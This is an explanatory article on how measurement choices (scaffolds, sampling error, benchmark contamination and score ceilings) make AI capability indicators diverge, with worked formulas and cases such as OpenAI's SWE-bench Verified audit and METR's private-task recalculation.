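# Spurious Divergence Among AI Indicators: How Measurement Makes Signals Disagree, and How to Check

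## What a disagreement between AI indicators is, and how measurement can produce one

Spurious divergence is a disagreement between measures of artificial intelligence caused by how they are taken rather than by a change in the AI systems. For example, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar turn-based games. In its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, attributes nearly all of the difference to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory.

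### The indicators, and why people compare them

An indicator is a regularly reported quantity that people use to track what AI systems can do, what goes into building them, how widely people use them or what harm they cause. The most familiar kind is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR introduced this measure in 2025. Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number per model. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Training compute figures are estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Other indicators are simple counts, such as how many developers disclose a given fact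 about their models or how many incidents a database logs in a year.

No single AI indicator makes the others redundant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no single, continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists, which leaves policymakers to work from a patchwork of benchmarks and other sources.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that independent trend lines (compute growth, benchmark saturation, task horizons) can check one another. Confidence should rise when they converge, and a divergence should be treated as a sign of uncertainty. The review advises against using indicators as automatic "trip wires", because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when a system crosses one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing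 AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to proposing a trigger. For the risk that AI comes to automate AI research, they propose to quantify progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks it.

Both uses depend on changes in the numbers reflecting changes in AI capabilities. If a new scaffold lifts a score above the baseline, a trend-break rule could trigger safety measures that the model doesn't warrant. The opposite error is worse, since a real acceleration could go undetected. The argument from converging trend lines also requires the lines to be independent, but they often share inputs. Epoch finds a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, but it computes the ECI from those benchmarks, which accounts for much of the agreement.

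### What goes into a reading

A reading is the value an indicator shows at a given time, as distinct from the true level of whatever it tracks. A simple model of the relation is:

reading = f(true level; version, conditions, coverage) + random error

Version means the instrument's question set, its answer key, its scoring rule and the statistical formula that turns results into a headline number. Conditions are the circumstances of the test, such as the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Coverage is the set of models, tasks, companies or events included in the figure. Random error is chance variation in which questions the test contains and in how the model answers on a given run. A measurement artifact is a change in the reading caused by how something is measured, counted or reported.

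The model is related to one that psychologists use for mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses a version for language models. In this version, a benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few underlying capabilities, plus an error specific to that benchmark. Each weight is how much the benchmark depends on that capability.

Test conditions alone can make measurements of the same model disagree widely. In 2024 the developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but says it usually cannot tell which setting is responsible because people who run benchmarks often do not report their prompts and temperatures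 (the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers). Scoring rules also affect results. Several older models score below the 25% expected from blind guessing on GPQA Diamond because answers in the wrong format get no credit.

The size of such influences across a whole field is harder to determine. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard for open models. Information about who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variance that matters for ranking, more than the model's architecture or deployment type. Some of that 9% may reflect real differences between models, because the contributor category also captures unrecorded differences in training.

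### From readings to a divergence

A divergence is a gap between two indicators' readings that is larger than expected from their usual relationship. Identifying one requires knowing that relationship first, because two indicators rarely share a scale, and a raw difference between a time horizon in hours and a score in percent is meaningless.

Suppose that indicators A and B both rise in a straight line with the same true level T:

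A = a₀ + a·T + m_A + e_A

B = b₀ + b·T + m_B + e_B

The m terms collect the effects of version, conditions and coverage, counted from zero in the period when an analyst learned how A and B usually move together. The e terms are random error. From past models the analyst knows that B is normally about k + (b/a)·A, where k is a constant. The divergence D is the observed B minus the B that this rule predicts from A. Substituting the two equations gives:

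D = (m_B − (b/a)·m_A) + (e_B − (b/a)·e_A)

T has dropped out, so AI progress at any speed moves both readings along their usual relation and opens no gap. A change in any of the other terms will open one. If two benchmarks normally gain 10 points a year each, and the people who run the second switch to a scaffold that adds 8 points, the second gains 18 and D is 8, even though the switch did not change the models themselves.

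The true level cancels out of D only while both indicators track the same one. When A tracks factual knowledge and B tracks programming, there are two true levels, and D gains the term b·(T_B − T_A). That term is a real divergence, because one ability has pulled ahead of the other. A divergence is spurious when the m terms account for it. When the e terms alone account for a gap, it is noise, and more data should shrink it.

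### Jumps, slopes and plateaus

The shape of a gap over time gives some evidence of its cause. A one-time change, such as a corrected answer key or a new scaffold, shifts one reading up or down, and the two lines then run parallel again at a new distance. A change of slope needs a cause that keeps growing, such as testing budgets that rise with every release or coverage that drifts year by year towards stronger models. Slopes are also easy to misread across a series of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that several tests reaching their limits in quick succession may look like an acceleration, but an observer cannot tell whether it is one without knowing the tests' relative difficulty.

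Flattening, where one reading stops rising while its partner continues, can occur without any change in the instrument. A percentage, for example, cannot exceed 100. A model that improves from 90% to 99% correct gains 9 points, and improving again to 99.9% adds only 0.9, yet each step cuts the errors tenfold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a rich and a poor developer whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. It proves that the gap between them shrinks to zero in the long run on any measure that has an upper bound and never falls as compute grows. But the "number of nines" of reliability, log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, has no upper bound and rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On that scale, the richer developer's lead keeps widening.

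The same test results therefore support both "the gap is closing" and "the gap is growing". Both readings are correct, and the right scale depends on what the user values. Someone who needs a fixed job done nearly perfectly will stop noticing the difference between the two developers, while someone who cares about each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) will notice it more and more. A bounded measure and an unbounded one are usually related by a curve, so an analyst who extends the relation as a straight line will eventually report a divergence caused by the straight-line assumption.

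### How much disagreement is ordinary

Indicators that work perfectly well still disagree, and the size of their normal disagreement sets the bar for an abnormal one. Epoch AI measured it for pairs of benchmarks with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the same models and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Across 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair, the median was 0.73. It was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (Epoch's description of its method gives 15 benchmarks and attaches the two category figures the other way round; the numbers above follow its summary.)

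Two benchmarks can be strongly correlated and still order many pairs of models differently. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. The share is about a quarter at a correlation of 0.68 and about a fifth at 0.79. It is therefore not unusual for one benchmark to put model X ahead of model Y and another to reverse them.

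For today's leading models, the true agreement is probably weaker still. Epoch warns that its correlations rest on few observations and depend on the range of models tested. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 lacks the wide range that raises these correlations. People who watch for divergences mostly compare recent models with one another, so the old models' contribution to the 0.73 doesn't apply to their comparisons.

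Other studies estimate how much of the variation in scores a single common dimension can capture, and the results depend heavily on which tests and models they include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) at 79.4% for another set, and *Messier* (2026) at 54.8% for 55 models on five groups of tasks in which models act as agents. Even where the common dimension is strong, particular pairs of tests can be nearly unrelated. The first of these studies finds a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. An analyst who expected those two to move together would constantly see anomalies. The sensible baseline for judging whether two indicators disagree is how that particular pair has been related in the past, among models of similar age.

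### The sampling error of a benchmark score

Random error is the easiest term in the model to quantify. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score the AI being tested would get on the whole pool. If each of n questions is marked right or wrong and p is the share answered correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

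GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about 71% to 83%. If two such scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and a 95% range of about 8 points either way. Two equally able models could therefore score 73% and 80% by chance.

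Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which reduces the error in the measured difference because models usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.2 points to 3. The method also works for one model under two scaffolds on the same benchmark, but it can't be used across two different benchmarks, which have no questions in common, and a divergence usually involves two benchmarks. A divergence over time involves four scores, one before and one after on each indicator. If all four have independent errors of 3 points, the gap between the two changes has a standard error of 6 points. Pairing the models within each benchmark, again with a correlation of 0.5, reduces it to 4.2.

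Whether a score's margin of error should include the chance variation from which questions were chosen depends on the claim being made. In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone who uses a score as a sign of AI progress is making a claim about generalized accuracy, and so needs the wider interval that includes this variation.

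Published error bars, where they exist, tend to be too small. Questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage, and Miller shows that accounting for this can triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalyzes one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

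### All of a gap, part of it, or none

To know how much of a divergence is spurious, we have to measure the size of a measurement artifact as well as find it. Suppose that a gap of 12 points opens between two benchmarks in the same year that one of them adopts a new scaffold. If the scaffold added 12 points to the gap, it explains all of it. If it added 5, the other 7 still need a cause. The scaffold may also have made no difference for these models, in which case the whole gap is still unexplained.

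Measurement artifacts can also hide a real gap. If models fall 6 points behind the expected pace on the skill a benchmark tests, but its maintainers remove faulty questions at the same time and every score rises by 6 points, the scores stay on trend. Total scores can hide differences too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, describes three pairs whose overall scores move together, although the answers to individual questions fit two separate traits better than the totals would suggest. People seldom check individual answers when two indicators agree, so such an error can last much longer than a false alarm.

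## Contamination: when models have seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It raises the score on the affected benchmark without changing most other indicators, so it can make two measures that used to move together diverge.

### How test material gets into training data

Public code is one way a model can see a benchmark's answers, even if nobody has copied the benchmark itself. A bug-fixing benchmark consists of real bugs from open-source projects and the fixes that the projects' own programmers wrote. AI developers train on recent copies of the same projects, which already include the fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six such benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the benchmarks' fixes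 were still in place in the projects' code. Release notes, bug reports and discussions of a fix contain much of the same information in words.

Test questions also appear word for word in training data, because people re-post them and dataset builders collect the copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Olmo's developers had filtered their data to remove test questions, and had reported ZebraLogic scores. They have since corrected the error.

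Filters do much worse on rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the text looks. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked. Standard filters look for shared strings of text. Together, all the filters they tried removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times. But developers now also have models rewrite existing text for more training data, which creates more rewordings of any test question in that text.

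A model can benefit from exposure to a test without remembering the answers. For example, if it knows how a project is laid out, it has less searching to do. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave a coding agent a bug from Django, a widely used web framework, and then the same bug with the project's names disguised. The agent submitted the same fix both times, but it took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, so the second attempt would have failed under a tighter limit on actions.

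### How much exposure adds to a score

Let p be the honest pass rate, meaning the share of items that the model would pass with no exposure. Let c be the share of items that it has seen in some form, and r the chance that exposure turns a failure into a pass. The model passes a share p of the unseen items. On the seen items it passes p plus a fraction r of those it would have failed, or p + r·(1 − p). Weighting the two groups by their size gives:

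observed score = (1 − c)·p + c·[p + r·(1 − p)] = p + c·r·(1 − p)

With p = 0.60, c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the observed score is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.66. The model would score 0.60 on a private benchmark of the same difficulty, which it cannot have seen. The two scores differ by 6 points although the benchmarks test the same ability.

The gap between public and private scores changes as models improve. Suppose the next model has an honest pass rate of 0.70 and its training data cover twice as many of the public items, so c = 0.6. It scores 0.79 on the public benchmark and 0.70 on the private one, gains of 13 and 10 points. A third model, with p = 0.90 and the same exposure, scores 0.93 and 0.90, gains of 14 and 20 points. Contamination made progress look faster on the public benchmark at first, then slower, because a stronger model fails fewer items and so has fewer failures that exposure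 can turn into passes.

The formula assumes that seen items are as hard as unseen ones, that exposure never turns a pass into a failure, and that seeing one item does not help with others. It also requires the value of c for the items that were scored. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a benchmark that went into training from the share of exposed items in the set an auditor examines. The two are equal only if the auditor examines the whole benchmark.

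### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug fixes and similar changes from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three expert engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and the faulty ones had been removed. For the next year and a half, announcements of new models routinely included scores on it.

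On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

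The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't request. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults. These percentages apply to problems that were hard for o3 and are weak evidence about the other 362. Flawed tests also limit how high an honest solver can score.

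The same flaws helped expose contamination. If a test demands a detail that the task description leaves out, a model that supplies the detail has either guessed it or learned it elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

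OpenAI then tested for recall more widely. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

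All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone.

This is strong evidence that c is above zero for all three models. It doesn't show how large c is, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model recalled. It doesn't show r either, because a model may remember a fix it could have written anyway, or remember a fix and still fail. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 bugs that all ten leading systems failed to fix, although the fixes were probably in their training data. For 16 of these bugs, the systems looked in the wrong place.

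If exposure explains GPT-5.2's success on all 31 near-impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, then its effect on those tasks added 6.2 points to the model's overall score. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, and exposure may also have helped on other tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" therefore goes further than its published numbers support.

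### Two attempts to measure the inflation

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring r on the same benchmark. They disguised its projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files and rewriting the code around each bug so that it behaved as before. They checked that the bug was still there and that the other tests still passed. If a model relies only on general skill, its pass rate should hardly change. All four models they tested did worse:

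| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Most of the drop in scores came from the new names. Rewording the bug report alone lowered one model's score by 2 points and didn't change the scores of two others.

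In a separate test, the team found signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. With the disguised score as p and c set to 0.65 (or 1 for Gemini's selected tasks), the formula gives r between 0.20 and 0.28. So even when a model has seen most of a benchmark, exposure may turn only about a quarter of its failures into passes. This estimate is rough because a disguise can leave some memories usable, which makes r look too small, or make the tasks harder for every model, which makes r look too large.

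To rule out the second possibility, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model came out. It passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring, but a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a change of that size.

Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks and left the rest unchanged. Their method first tests whether a model was trained on a project. It shows the model the start of code snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere, and counts how often the model completes them exactly. It then checks whether the fix for a task was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen material well. For most of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified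 as of October 2025, it left 174 of the 500 tasks.

The top entry solved 78.8% of all tasks and 74.7% of those 174, a relative drop of 5.2%. The largest drop among the ten entries was 11.8%. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, every entry's score fell by at least 20%.

Part of the overall drop occurs because the tasks left after the filter are harder. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of the remaining tasks, perhaps because programmers are more likely to rewrite complicated code later. If we weight the remaining tasks to match the original mix, the top entry's drop shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.2, and the largest drop of any entry shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.3. The result for the one-to-four-hour tasks is based on at most 25 tasks.

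Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. They conclude that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still reflects real trends, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's verdict. But the formula predicts some of this decrease even if models depend on exposure as much as ever, because c·r·(1 − p) gets smaller as p rises. The study also includes no models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the models OpenAI questioned, so the two findings concern different generations.

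### Ways to detect contamination

Developers of closed models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer exposure from how a model behaves. The main methods measure different parts of the formula.

| Method | What a positive result indicates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall probe | Some items were in training, so c is above zero | Good guesses; hints from the questioner |
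| Canary string | The benchmark's own files were in training | Copies that lack the string |
| Fresh or post-cutoff items | The full inflation, c·r·(1 − p) | New items that are harder or easier |
| Private split | The full inflation, c·r·(1 − p) | Private items of a different kind |
| Reworded items | The part of the inflation tied to exact wording | Rewording that changes the difficulty |

Recall probes need a baseline because models can often guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file for SWE-bench bugs up to 76% of the time. They were also right up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark, so much of the 76% may be guesswork.

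Exact reproduction is much stronger evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained as assistants). Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then left to keep writing. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and reproduced a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9%.

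The paper then recomputes the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place among the four models to last. That correction is too harsh because it assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked items without having seen them. A fairer check is its score on the items that did not leak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE scored 91% overall and, going by the paper's figures, about 86% on those items. On HumanEval, only six problems had not leaked, and ERNIE solved all six. The inflation could still be larger than this comparison suggests, because a model may have trained on items it never writes out.

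For the same reason, a negative result from a probe is weak evidence. In *Excess Separability* (2026), existing detectors did little better than chance at telling unseen benchmark questions from ones that small models had seen only once or twice in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators report "no contamination detected" as a result limited by their method and access.

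A canary string is a unique piece of text placed in a benchmark's files so that model developers can filter out any document that contains it. A model that reproduces the string has trained on the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings, along with password protection for published tests. But re-posted questions do not include the string, and it was never in the open-source projects from which SWE-bench takes its answers.

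Fresh items avoid these problems if they match the old ones in difficulty. The best-known early example is GSM1K, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. Some model families scored lower on GSM1K, while some leading models did about as well as on the original. If the difficulty doesn't match, the comparison can be badly misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the 110 newer tasks, a gap of almost 30 points. The disguise lowered its score on the older tasks by only 11.2 points, so most of the gap is probably due to the newer tasks being harder.

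Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a private split has another drawback, which is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Rotating in new questions keeps a test fresh but makes scores from different years harder to compare. They suggest combining stable questions, which link one year to the next, with hidden ones that are refreshed.

Rewording a test question changes its text but not the task, so a model that has memorized the original should do worse on the new version. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this on small models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test set scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. For models trained only on the legitimate training questions, the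 figure was −1.2. The subtraction is essential because, on one benchmark, clean models also scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items, which the rewording had made harder.

The method failed for models that had trained on the reworded questions, and a third set of questions, newly written, was needed to catch them. *CleanScore* (2026) raises the related problem that training on the original wording may also help a model answer the paraphrase. To the extent that it does, the comparison misses real contamination.

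Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and on reworded ones. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. If every model has seen about the same share of a test, all scores rise together and the order stays the same. A ranking can therefore be sound even as scores on the benchmark diverge from those on a private one. However, the 47 models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the large difference between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that models' exposure to test questions is now less even.

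### Experiments with deliberate contamination

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure by putting a known amount of test material into a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data. The share of problems solved changed little with up to 10 copies, then jumped to its ceiling at around 100.

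The gain came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to about zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models. Further training on fresh text weakened the memorization. Adding randomness to how the model chose its words also weakened it, cutting accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in the heavily contaminated models.

Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result with larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters). They used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They split its 250 problems in half and wrote four semantic duplicates of each problem in the first half. They swapped these 500 examples into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. This matched the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's real training data, four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples. They trained comparison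 models on 10,000 clean examples.

After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the half of the problems with duplicates. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, for which they had seen no duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this second gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

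The models in the two experiments differed in ability as well as size. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost no MATH problems without having seen them, so they had little ability to build on and could only memorize. The larger models could already solve many MuSR problems and seem to have learned how such problems work. This breaks the formula's assumption that exposure helps only with the items seen. If seeing half of a benchmark's questions improves performance on the other half, neither removing the seen questions nor rewording them recovers the honest pass rate.

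Whether such a gain counts as contamination depends on how well it carries over to other benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on a second benchmark of detective stories and saw no improvement, which suggests that it had learned something specific to MuSR. But Olmo 3 was already close to chance on that benchmark, so this is weak evidence. In another experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP raised the model's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like ordinary learning. They concede that if developers aim to train on every common type of task, this kind of shallow learning may be good enough in practice.

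Adding clean training data can raise a benchmark score more than contamination does. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples alone, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million. A high score on a public test is therefore not a sign of contamination by itself.

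### Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's private tasks

A gap between results on public and private tasks can also be unrelated to exposure. METR bases its time horizons on about 230 tasks, of which about 15% are public. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

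Contamination would produce this pattern, in which one model does far better than the others on tasks with publicly available solutions. METR traced the drop to a handful of tasks by comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve. Almost all of the improvement came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research problems. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one problem, and from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three others.

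All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks removes the whole group and changes the kind of work tested as well as the chance of exposure. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to optimize something, for instance by making a program run faster. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization tasks described in Anthropic's documentation for the model. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench material.

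The denial and the checks don't settle the matter, because Anthropic has an interest in the answer and simple checks can miss light exposure. But the explanation based on task type accounts for why the drop is concentrated in one group of tasks, without assuming hidden training data. The drop is also within METR's ordinary uncertainty, since its confidence intervals often run from half to double the estimate. METR concludes that the case probably shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon. A set of private optimization problems of similar length would help test for contamination. If Opus 4.6 did as well on them as on RE-Bench, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

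## Ceilings: when a benchmark can no longer register gains

A model's ability can rise while its benchmark score barely moves, either because it already passes nearly every question or because the questions it still fails have faults that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The benchmark then falls behind harder tests and other indicators, and progress seems to have slowed.

### Why a bounded score flattens

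Educational testers often describe the chance that a solver passes a question with a logistic curve:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the solver's ability and d is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and extra ability raises the score at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit. The rate falls to 9 points per unit at a score of 90%, and to about 1 at 99%.

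Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and that two benchmarks have questions of difficulty 0 and difficulty 4:

| Year | Ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 73% |

In the first year the easier benchmark gains 23 points and the harder one gains 3. In the fifth year the easier one gains 1 point and the harder one gains 23. Someone who looked only at the last two years would see scores stall on the easier test and rise quickly on the harder one, although the underlying pace of progress never changed.

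Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Under the logistic model, the log-odds equal θ − d, so both benchmarks in the table gain exactly 1 every year. If a ceiling is the only cause of a divergence, converting both scores to log-odds should close most of the gap.

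Converting scores to log-odds may not close the whole gap, because real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Take a test with half its questions at difficulty 0 and half at difficulty 4. Its log-odds rise by 0.45 when ability goes from 2 to 3, but by 0.90 when ability goes from 5 to 6. The first step looks small because the model already gets most of the easy questions right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong.

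SWE-bench Verified shows the pattern in practice. Its best score rose by only 6 points in the six months before February 2026, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum, kept to a straight line of 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. (METR's time horizon has no maximum on paper either, but METR cannot measure it reliably once models complete most of the longest tasks in its suite.)

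### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the top models are bunched together far below that limit, since a new kind of model might separate them again. They concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

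Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

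The count depends heavily on how they calculate the error. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, n, but they divide by √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would make the largest look unsaturated at almost any scores. However, dividing by √n exaggerates the error for each benchmark. If the best model scores 80% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 77%, dividing by √n gives a standard error of 12.3 points and an index of 0.94, which is very high. Dividing by n gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an index of 0.26, which they would call low.

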